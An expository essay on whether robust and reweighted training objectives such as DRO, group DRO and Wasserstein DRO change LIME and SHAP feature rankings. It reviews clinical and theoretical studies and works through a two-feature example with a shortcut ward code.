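# Do robust training objectives change which features a model relies on? What local explanation rankings can show

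## The comparison and the conclusion people draw from it

Predictive models in medicine, lending and many other fields work from tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age or a blood test result. The model uses the features of a case to make a prediction, for instance the risk that the patient will die within 48 hours. Many of these models are too complicated to read directly, so researchers use explanation methods that score how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Averaging the scores over many cases gives a feature ranking, a list of the features from most to least important.

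Researchers also use these rankings to compare ways of training. Ordinary training can produce a model that does well on average but badly for some group of patients, and robust training objectives are meant to prevent this. Researchers train one model the ordinary way and another with a robust objective, explain both, and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, they tend to conclude that the robust model uses different and better features. If the rankings match, they conclude that the robust model works the same way as the ordinary one. Both conclusions rest on assumptions that the comparison does not test.

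### Ordinary and robust training

A learner is a model class together with the objective and procedure used to train it. The model class is a family of functions, such as logistic regressions or decision trees, and the objective is the quantity that training minimizes. Changing any of these parts can change the feature ranking. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compares four model classes trained to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The four models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked last for the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh for a support vector machine and third for a set of boosted trees. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of the objective therefore has to keep the model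 class fixed.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ denotes the features of case $i$, $y_i$ is its true outcome, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. Every case has equal weight, so a group that makes up 5% of the data contributes 5% of the terms. A model can therefore rely on shortcut features, which predict the outcome in most of the training data but fail in some group or at some site. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the standard example of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. A model trained on them can score well by using the background.

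A robust objective replaces the average loss with something closer to the worst-case loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the loss under the least favorable distribution in some set, which may consist of predefined groups of patients or of all distributions near the training data. The clinical motive is that models that are accurate on average "may underperform drastically for some subpopulations" (*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, 2021).

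### From local scores to a ranking

A local explanation is a set of scores, one per feature, that describes how a model behaves around one case. Most local explanations in this literature come from two methods.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, in which the copies closest to the original count most. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, describes this method. A feature's LIME coefficient is its weight in that linear model.

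SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and uses a rule from game theory to divide it among the features. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example where the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. Age might account for +2 percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medications for −1, which add up to the 5-point difference.

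Either kind of score can shift when the training changes. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compares explanations of the same lung cancer patient under two versions of a boosted-tree model. LIME gave age a coefficient of 0.15 when the model was trained on balanced classes and 0.01 when it was trained on data with the original imbalance. This is only one patient, and part of the drop may be due to scale. A model trained on data in which the disease is rare tends to give everyone low probabilities, which leaves less room for large coefficients.

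To get from single patients to a ranking, researchers usually take absolute values and average. Li (2026), in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, did so for a model of heart-failure risk with 15 features. Li drew 50 patients at random from the test set, ran LIME on each, and computed for every feature $j$

$$I_j=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big|w_j^{(i)}\big|$$

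where $w_j^{(i)}$ is the LIME coefficient of feature $j$ for patient $i$. This is the averaged absolute coefficient. Without the absolute value, a feature that raises the risk of some patients and lowers that of others could average out to nothing. The feature with the largest $I_j$ goes to the top of the ranking; in Li's study it was the left ventricular ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, at 0.29. The SHAP version of the ranking has the same form, with SHAP values in place of the coefficients.

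Li found that the two methods agreed on the top three features and took this as validation of the ranking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was a logistic regression, which is already close to linear, and two methods that summarize the same few coefficients will usually agree on the largest.

### A running example

In an invented example with two features, a hospital wants to predict an outcome $y$, which is +1 for patients who deteriorate and −1 for those who do not. The first feature is a laboratory value equal to $y$ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is unrelated to the patient's ward. The second feature is a ward code, which equals $y$ for 90% of patients and $-y$ for the other 10%. Perhaps staff move patients they expect to deteriorate to a particular ward, and their expectations are usually right.

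The ward code is a shortcut feature. A model that used only this feature would be right about nine patients in ten and wrong about all the others. The laboratory value is noisy, but equally noisy for every patient.

Suppose an analyst trains two models of the same class on these patients, one with ERM and one with a robust objective meant to reduce errors on patients whose ward code is misleading. The analyst explains both models with LIME and ranks each model's features by their average absolute coefficients. With only two features, the rankings either match or reverse. The analyst will be tempted to report that the robust objective stopped the model from relying on its shortcut if the laboratory value moves to the top, and that the objective made no difference if the rankings match.

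### The premises

Written out, the argument behind both reports has five premises.

1. The local scores describe the model. A feature with a high score has to be one on which the model's output really depends. *CardioMeta* (2026), a paper on predicting diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, leans on this premise when it recommends SHAP as a way to verify that a model uses coherent medical evidence and no "implausible shortcuts."

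2. Averaging keeps what matters. The average reduces all the explained cases to one number per feature, and whatever the robust objective changed must still be visible in that number. In the running example the objective is aimed at a tenth of the patients. A change confined to them would make up only a tenth of the terms in the average.

3. The difference between the rankings exceeds chance. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same model can disagree. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which tested what happens to rankings when a numerical feature is cut into bins, simply repeating LIME with another random seed disturbed the order more than the binning did.

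4. Both models were explained on comparable data. The patients should be alike, and so should the data from which LIME or SHAP takes its replacement values. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups, because the scores are not calibrated across populations. Researchers nevertheless compare whole hospitals. *FedEHR-Agents* (2026) sets SHAP results for 48-hour mortality from three hospitals next to each other. It treats the features they share as transferable clinical knowledge and the differences in their SHAP values as signs of local patients and practice. Read that way, almost any pattern of results would have fitted.

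5. Equal rankings mean equal reliance. Reliance is how far a model's outputs or accuracy depend on a feature, and one measures it by changing the feature and watching what happens. A ranking keeps only the order. If both models in the running example put the ward code first, the robust model could still give it half the weight that the ERM model does, and the two rankings would be identical.

Chance and mismatched data are the main threats to the conclusion that a robust objective changed the model. The conclusion that nothing changed can be wrong if the last premise fails, since a ranking can stay the same while the weights behind it change considerably. Concluding that the model uses "better features" also requires knowing which features will still work for other patients or in another hospital, which is not among the listed premises. The setup of the running example provides that knowledge,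 but a hospital with 200 columns of patient data usually doesn't have it.

### Different rankings and similar rankings

The clearest examples of the claim that robust training leads to better features come from image studies, where researchers look at explanations as pictures instead of ranked lists. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares three bird classifiers using Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction. The map for the ERM model spreads over the background. The map for a model trained with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off predefined group, covers parts of the bird, and the map for the paper's own method covers most of the bird. The paper concludes that its method suppresses the background shortcut.

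*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from medical images. It uses counterfactual explanations, which are images altered to show what would change the classifier's answer. In one dataset, the images generated for the ERM classifier removed a medical device and left the disease alone, while those generated for the DRO classifier barely changed the area of the shortcut. General quality scores for the altered images were similar for the two classifiers, and only a score designed around the known shortcut separated them. This is fairly good evidence, but it depends on the researchers knowing in advance where the shortcut was.

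The same inference has less support in tabular data. In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) trained models to tell Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment in 757 people, with and without methods for reducing sex bias. They ran LIME before and after debiasing a logistic regression. The significant features for men and women did not overlap before debiasing, but caregiving skills and atrophy in one brain region were significant for both sexes afterwards, and they write that the intervention "recalibrated the model." The comparison covers eight patients, all chosen because the first model got them wrong and the second got them right, so the explanations were likely to differ somewhat. The debiasing method also changes feature values to weaken their link with sex, so the two models learned from different inputs.

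In the same paper, Neufang and colleagues draw the opposite inference about a second model, debiased by another method. They ranked its features by mean absolute SHAP value and found well-known markers of the disease at the top, including a standard cognitive test score and age. They conclude that debiasing redistributed importance "without fundamentally altering the biological basis of the model." But the SHAP analysis covers only the debiased model, so there is no earlier SHAP ranking to compare it with.

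Other studies vary something other than the objective and conclude from similar rankings that the model is unchanged. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) trains boosted trees on three sets of features, from a full hospital record down to what a crew could measure at a mass-casualty scene. Oxygen support, breathing and level of consciousness stay near the top, and the paper infers that "the core structure of model reasoning is preserved." *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) trains four versions of a diabetes model that differ in the size of an internal representation. Glucose ranks first in all four, followed by body mass index and age, and the paper takes this as evidence of genuine clinical signal. Glucose is a plausible top predictor of diabetes, but the consistency adds little evidence because four models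 trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. In the running example, all four might well rank the ward code first.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, come closest to this comparison, but with a fairness constraint instead of a robust objective. They trained four model classes on each of three tabular datasets: urinary tract infection in small children (7 features), repeat offending (9 features) and major bleeding in patients on blood thinners (210 features). They trained each model with and without a constraint that evens out error rates between Black and non-Black people, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.95 or 0.96 on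 every dataset for logistic regression. For neural networks, it was 0.61 on the infection data, 0.67 on the offending data and 0.91 on the bleeding data. Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that fairness constraints can substantially alter rankings, especially in complex models, and that the rankings for the bleeding data remained stable.

Their statistical test makes both conclusions less reliable than the correlations alone would. They test whether the two rankings are unrelated, and count them as stable if the test rules that out and as different if it doesn't. Even a strong correlation can fail such a test with seven features, while a much weaker one passes easily with 210. For boosted trees, they count a correlation of 0.82 as a change on the infection data but as stability on the bleeding data for non-Black patients.

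The feature ranking changed most in the neural network for urinary tract infection. Under the constraint, that network's recall, the share of infected children it catches, fell from 53% to about 1%, so a large change in ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using better features.

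## Robust and reweighting objectives, and when they change the fitted model

Comparing explanations of an ordinary model and a robust one makes sense only if the two models differ. A large enough model trained for long enough can end up with the same coefficients under either objective. Any difference between the two feature rankings then comes from chance or from the explanation method. In other cases, the robust objective shrinks the coefficients but mostly keeps their order, or it moves a different feature to the top.

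### The objectives

The simplest alternative to ERM gives each case $i$ a fixed weight $q_i$ and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=1$$

ERM is the special case in which every weight is $1/n$. Importance weighting often sets $q_i=1/(Kn_k)$ for each case $i$ in group $k$, where $K$ is the number of groups and $n_k$ is the size of group $k$, so every group has the same total weight. If the running example had 1,000 patients, each of the 100 with a misleading ward code would count nine times as much as each of the other 900.

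DRO does not fix the weights in advance. When its set contains every distribution $Q$ within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The distance $D$ is often a divergence, which compares the probability of each case under $Q$ with its probability under $P$. If $r_i$ is the ratio of the two for case $i$, the divergence is the average of $\phi(r_i)$ over the training cases, for some convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that a distribution in the ball can then contain only cases that are already in the training data. This kind of DRO therefore still reweights the training cases, with weights that depend on the current losses.

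The chi-square divergence uses $\phi(r)=(r-1)^2$. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is then

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ are the mean and variance of the losses across training cases. The second term penalizes a model that does much worse on some patients than on others. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead caps every ratio $r_i$ at $1/\alpha$, which makes the worst-case loss the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha=0.1$, only the tenth of patients with the largest losses count. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed algorithms for both versions that were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that go through the full dataset at every step.

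Neither version requires knowing which patients belong to a vulnerable group. But a recording error can also cause a large loss, and the objective then gives that patient extra weight.

With $R_k$ as the average loss in group $k$, the group DRO objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K} R_k(f)$$

This is also a form of DRO, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* explains. The set of distributions consists of all mixtures of the groups, and the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed a group for each combination of outcome and shortcut value. For example, waterbirds on land were one group and waterbirds on water were another.

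Their algorithm keeps a weight $g_k$ for each group and updates it after every training step:

$$g_k^{(t)}\ \propto\ g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu R_k(f^{(t-1)})\big)$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\nu=0.1$, if one group's loss is 2 higher than another's, its weight grows about 22% relative to the other's at each step. An earlier algorithm picked only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation case, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. A hospital would therefore have to suspect that the ward code was a problem before it could use group DRO to reduce the model's reliance on it.

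Wasserstein DRO lets the cases themselves change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other:

$$W(Q,P)=\inf_{\Pi}\int d(\xi,\xi')\,\Pi(\mathrm{d}\xi,\mathrm{d}\xi')$$

Here $\Pi$ ranges over all plans for moving probability from cases $\xi'$ in $P$ to cases $\xi$ in $Q$. A common choice for the cost of turning $(x,y)$ into $(x',y')$ is $\|x-x'\|+\kappa|y-y'|/2$, so a large $\kappa$ heavily penalizes changes to a patient's outcome. Training minimizes the largest expected loss over all $Q$ with $W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$. Such a $Q$ can contain patients whose laboratory values differ slightly from those of anyone in the training data, which no divergence ball allows.

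### Models that fit every training case

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that reweighting can leave the final model unchanged. Their result covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the losses, including methods whose weights change from step to step, so it applies to importance weighting, divergence DRO and group DRO.

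The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with squared loss and more features than cases. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Each training step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs $x_i$. The weights $q_i$ change the size of each multiple, but every step stays within the span of the inputs, the set of all their linear combinations. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that can be reached from the starting point by moving within this span fits all $n$ outcomes. Any training run from that starting point that brings the loss to zero therefore ends there, whatever weights it used.

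Suppose two cases have three features each: $(1,0,1)$ with outcome 1 and $(0,1,1)$ with outcome −1. Many coefficient vectors fit both cases, for example $(0,-2,1)$. But gradient descent from zero can reach only vectors of the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$, and of these only $(1,-1,0)$ fits both cases. Giving the second case a hundred times the weight of the first changes the path to that vector but not the endpoint.

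Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Five showed a 0 and one showed a 1. They trained a linear model with 784 coefficients, one per pixel, separately with ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. The training loss went to zero each time, and the three coefficient vectors converged to the same point.

With logistic loss, the coefficients keep growing without limit once the model classifies every case correctly, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. This direction does not depend on the weights either. Since it fixes the ratios between coefficients, it also fixes their ranking.

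The extension to neural networks relies on the fact that a very wide, fully connected network behaves during training almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues proved for squared loss that the difference between the reweighted and ERM networks' outputs on a test case goes to zero as the width grows. At large widths, LIME would therefore have almost no basis for distinguishing the two networks.

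These results require that the model can fit every training case, the weights settle at values above zero, the learning rate is small, training continues for a long time, and any penalty on large coefficients is weak. If training with a penalty still gets the training error below $\epsilon$, a wide network's outputs stay within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those of the unpenalized ERM network. In the MNIST check, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where the three methods ended up. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the coefficients no longer agreed.

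Experiments with deep networks mostly fit this account. On photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, under standard settings. With a strong penalty, ERM reached 37.8% and group DRO reached 86.7%. The results on bird photographs fit less well, since group DRO was already ahead under standard settings, at 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM. Zhai and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a general remedy and cite benchmarks of real applications where robust methods still brought no significant improvement.

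In more recent theoretical work, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) narrow the result by examining what happens before training ends. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With class weights, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70.

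They explain the delay with a simplified linear network, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If the common classes have $R$ times as many cases as the rare ones, the distinctions among common classes are about $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong, so the network learns them about $\sqrt{R}$ times faster. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency cancel this difference exactly. The weighted and unweighted networks still converge to the same final outputs. Two research groups comparing the same objectives on the same data could therefore disagree about whether reweighting changes the model if they stop training at different points.

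The other qualification concerns models with fewer coefficients than cases, which includes most regressions on clinical tables. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining of a network's last layer, which is a linear model. They assumed two classes with normally distributed features and the squared loss. Weights still work in this setting, but the weight that equalizes the two error rates depends on $\delta$, the number of features divided by the number of cases. For a rare class with share $p$ of the data, it is

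$$\frac{1-p}{p}+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2p-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. When $p=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, this ratio is 4 and the full formula gives 7. Once $\delta$ reaches $2p$, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

A weight can change a model's errors without changing its feature ranking. In the limit of unlimited data, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give coefficient vectors that point in the same direction with and without the weight. The weight shifts the intercept, which balances the errors, and multiplies all the coefficients by a common factor. Ranking the features by coefficient would therefore show no change, even though the error rates of the two classes had changed substantially.

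### Divergence balls and ordinary classifiers

DRO over a divergence ball can yield the same classifier as ordinary training, even when the model can't fit every case. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved versions of this result for different losses and model classes, and these differences matter for feature rankings.

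The most general version holds for any model class and uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. All wrong classifications have the same loss, so the worst distribution can only shift weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones. How much it can shift depends only on the error rate. Unless the worst-case error rate has already reached 100%, a model with fewer errors on the training distribution therefore also has fewer in the worst case, so minimizing one error rate minimizes the other.

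Practitioners rarely train with the 0–1 loss because it is too hard to optimize. For the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, and for the cross-entropy loss with several classes, Hu and colleagues proved that DRO and ERM lead to the same classifier, which picks the most likely outcome for every case. This result assumes that the model class contains all measurable functions and that training uses the true distribution instead of a finite sample. These assumptions may nearly hold for a large network trained on a great deal of data, but not for a logistic regression with 15 features.

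Even under those assumptions, only the predicted classes have to match, so the predicted probabilities can differ. LIME usually fits its explanations to those probabilities, so the explanations could change while every classification stays the same.

The result is weaker for finite data and restricted models. Hu and colleagues considered any gradient-trained model with a single numerical output, including logistic regression and neural networks. They proved that a DRO solution also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which gives large errors even more influence. The exponential loss, for instance, is steeper than the logistic loss. Switching ERM to a steeper loss can change the coefficients, and therefore the ranking, but the result gives little reason to think that the new model makes fewer errors when the population shifts. In regression, however, the training loss is usually also the one that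 matters afterwards, so a steeper loss can give real robustness, although it also gives outliers more influence.

These proofs require that each case can be reweighted separately, and they fail if whole groups must be reweighted together. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. On the dataset called adult, the error rate under the worst shift in class proportions was 30.4% for ERM, 30.4% for DRO over single cases and 19.1% for DRO over groups. The ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% with ERM to 18.7% with DRO over groups. On one smaller dataset, called blood, DRO over single cases also reduced the worst-shift error, from 62.3% to 53.5%, but DRO over groups reduced it to 36.7%.

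### Wasserstein DRO as a penalty

For logistic regression, Wasserstein DRO often amounts to a familiar penalty on large coefficients. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved that when changing an outcome is infinitely expensive ($\kappa\to\infty$), the worst-case problem becomes

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle}\big)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$$

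The radius $\varepsilon$ of the ball becomes the strength of the penalty because moving a patient's features by a distance $s$ changes $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ by at most $s\|\beta\|_*$, and the logistic loss changes by no more than $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ does. The ball allows an average movement of $\varepsilon$, so the average loss can rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. Moving a tiny share of the patients very far can bring the rise arbitrarily close to this limit.

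The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the one that measures distance between patients. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients. Euclidean distance gives the ℓ2 norm. A finite $\kappa$ adds a term to the objective for outcomes that may be wrong, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider that version more realistic for most applications. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives general conditions under which the equivalence with a penalty also holds for other losses, including some used in regression.

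Least squares with orthonormal features, which are uncorrelated and equally scaled, makes the effect on a ranking easy to see. If $b_j$ is the ordinary coefficient of feature $j$, an ℓ1 penalty leaves a separate problem for each feature:

$$\min_{\beta_j}\ \tfrac12(\beta_j-b_j)^2+\lambda|\beta_j|$$

The ℓ1 solution moves each $b_j$ toward zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda=0.3$, the coefficients (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) become (0.6, 0.2, 0). An ℓ2 penalty of the same strength multiplies them all by about 0.71, which gives (0.64, 0.36, 0.14). Both penalties preserve the order, but the ℓ1 penalty increases the ratio of the first coefficient to the second from 1.8 to 3, and a bar chart of importance scores would look quite different.

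The order can change if the penalty differs across features. Chen and Paschalidis describe a robust linear regression in which each feature $j$ may be off by its own amount $c_j$, which gives the penalty $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. In the orthonormal example, penalties of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 turn (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), so the second feature ranks first. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) puts feature weights into the Wasserstein distance, so that training guards more against shifts in some features than in others. A new ranking from such a model partly reflects the weights the analyst chose.

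Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, proved that no penalty on the coefficients reproduces Wasserstein DRO when a logistic regression contains categorical features and the worst case respects their possible values. They also simulated what happens when the analyst ignores that restriction. They used a single feature that could be only +1 or −1, with a true coefficient of 1, and treated it as an ordinary number. The worst-case distribution then put some probability on a patient whose feature equaled 15,312. The estimated coefficients were far too small, and the middle 70% of them excluded the true value at every sample size.

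The ward code in the running example is also a two-valued feature stored as a number. If an analyst applied the standard formula to it, its coefficient could fall, and the analyst might conclude that robust training had detected the shortcut. But the fall would come partly from protecting against ward codes that can't exist. Selvi and colleagues note that choosing the radius by cross-validation may reduce the problem, but they still advise against treating categories as continuous.

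### When the ranking reverses

The running example has only two features and many patients, so no linear model can fit every case, and reweighting can change the coefficients. The model has no intercept, and its coefficients are $w_1$ for the laboratory value and $w_2$ for the ward code. The weighted average of the product of the ward code and the outcome is $m$. With ordinary weights, $m=0.9-0.1=0.8$.

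The laboratory value has a mean square of 2, of which its noise contributes 1, and its average product with the outcome is 1. Its average product with the ward code is $m$, because the noise is unrelated to the ward. Least squares then requires

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&m\\ m&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ m\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1=\frac{1-m^2}{2-m^2},\quad w_2=\frac{m}{2-m^2}$$

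For ERM this gives coefficients of 0.26 for the laboratory value and 0.59 for the ward code. Equal group weights make $m=0$, and the coefficients become 0.5 and 0. The table lists the solutions for other weights.

| Share of total weight on patients with a misleading ward code | Laboratory value | Ward code |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ERM) | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 19% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 50% (equal group weights) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
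| 90% | 0.26 | −0.59 |

Group DRO also gives weights of 0.5 and 0, but for a different reason. The average squared errors in the two groups are $(1-w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2$ where the ward code is right and $(1-w_1+w_2)^2+w_1^2$ where it is misleading. For any $w_1$ below 1, moving $w_2$ away from zero in either direction increases one of them. Group DRO minimizes the larger error, so it sets $w_2=0$, and minimizing $(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2$ then gives $w_1=0.5$.

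The change makes predictions less accurate for most patients. ERM has an average squared error of 0.09 for patients whose ward code is right and 1.82 for those whose code is misleading, or 0.26 overall. Group DRO has an average squared error of 0.5 in both groups. If the noise is normally distributed, ERM classifies 91% of all patients correctly but only 11% of those with a misleading code, while group DRO classifies 84% correctly in each group.

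Equal weights and group DRO agree here because the laboratory value is equally noisy for everyone. If it were noisier for the patients with a misleading code, group DRO would give the ward code a negative coefficient to reduce their loss, while equal weights would still give it zero. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of weights reproduces the DRO solution when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, under mild conditions on the model class, but those weights need not be equal. For non-convex losses, which are typical of deep networks, there may be no such weights. In their two-case counterexample, DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

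The size of the change also depends on how much robustness the analyst requires. The two coefficients cross when the patients with a misleading code carry about 19% of the weight, which means each of them counts a little more than twice as much as each of the others. In the group version of chi-square DRO, the coefficients cross at a radius of about 0.092. A smaller radius still lowers the ward code's coefficient and raises the laboratory value's, but neither change would show in a ranking.

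Plain shrinkage can also reverse this ranking. Adding $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the average squared error of ERM ranks the laboratory value first once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.2. At $\lambda = 2.2$, both coefficients are 0.2, and the average squared error is still 1.04 for patients with a misleading code and 0.40 for the rest. The reversal comes from the features' units. The laboratory value has a larger spread than the ward code, so it needs a smaller coefficient for the same effect and incurs a smaller penalty. If both features are first rescaled to the same spread, no value of $\lambda$ reverses the order.

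The number of columns also matters. Suppose the hospital had 200 columns for 150 patients, and the patients' records were linearly independent. The result of Zhai and colleagues would then apply, so training for long enough with equal group weights and no penalty would give the same coefficients as ERM, and the ward code would keep the same rank.

In the last row of the table, patients with a misleading code carry 90% of the weight, which is too much. The ward code's coefficient is −0.59, so the code now counts as evidence for the opposite outcome, and the model would misclassify most of the patients that ERM got right. Yet ranking its features by absolute value gives exactly the same order and scores as for the ERM model.

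## What it means to rely on a feature, and how to test it

To distinguish the ERM model from one that uses the ward code backwards, an analyst has to change the ward code and watch the output, or look at the patients whose code is misleading. Researchers do both, and with neural networks they also examine the network's intermediate computations. These methods measure different things, so a feature can matter a great deal by one measure and not at all by another.

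### Four notions of reliance

Output dependence is how far the model's output moves when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If $x_j'$ is a replacement value for feature $j$ and $x_{-j}$ stands for the other features, it is

$$D_j=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x)-f(x_{-j},x_j')\big|$$

The formula doesn't use the true outcomes. In the running example, the ERM coefficient of the ward code is 0.59, so flipping the code from −1 to +1 raises the output by 1.18.

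Accuracy loss is how much worse the predictions get when the analyst scrambles a feature, giving each patient the value of another patient picked at random:

$$A_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x_{-j},x_j'),y\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\big]$$

This is also called permutation importance. If half the patients in the running example deteriorate, scrambling the ward code raises the ERM model's average squared error from 0.26 to 0.96.

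Group failure is low accuracy on cases where a shortcut is misleading. For example, the ERM model is 11% accurate for patients with a misleading ward code.

A feature is internally present if it can be recovered from the values inside a neural network. Researchers usually check this by training a simple classifier to predict the feature from the network's last hidden layer. The network's own final layer may give no weight to the values that encode the feature, so a feature can be present without affecting the output.

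Output dependence and accuracy loss are the two forms of reliance. Reliance can cause group failure, and internal presence only makes reliance possible. The table applies the first three notions to three of the linear models from the running example.

| Training | Change in output when the ward code flips | Change in squared error when it is scrambled | Accuracy for patients with a misleading code |
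|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.18 | +0.69 | 11% |
| Group DRO | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 90% of the weight on misleading codes | 1.18 | −0.69 | over 99% |

The model in the last row depends on the ward code exactly as much as the ERM model does, but scrambling the code improves its predictions. An analyst who looked only at patients with a misleading code would think this model was the best of the three, although it is wrong for 89% of the other patients.

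### Duplicate columns and small groups

Suppose the hospital stores the ward code in two columns that always agree. ERM then has many equally good solutions, because any two coefficients that add up to 0.59 give every real patient the same prediction. A tiny ℓ2 penalty would split the weight evenly between the columns.

With an even split, flipping one column moves the output by 0.59 instead of 1.18. Scrambling one column raises the squared error by 0.17, while scrambling the laboratory value raises it by 0.28. Storing the ward code twice therefore moves the laboratory value from second to first in permutation importance, even though no patient's prediction changes. Scrambling both columns together brings the increase in error back to 0.69.

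Accuracy for patients with a misleading code is 11% however the weight is split between the two columns. Accuracy therefore correctly measures the harm the shortcut does, but it can't show which column is responsible. Checking which columns the network represents internally can't show this either, because each column can be inferred from the other, so a network that used only one would still seem to contain both.

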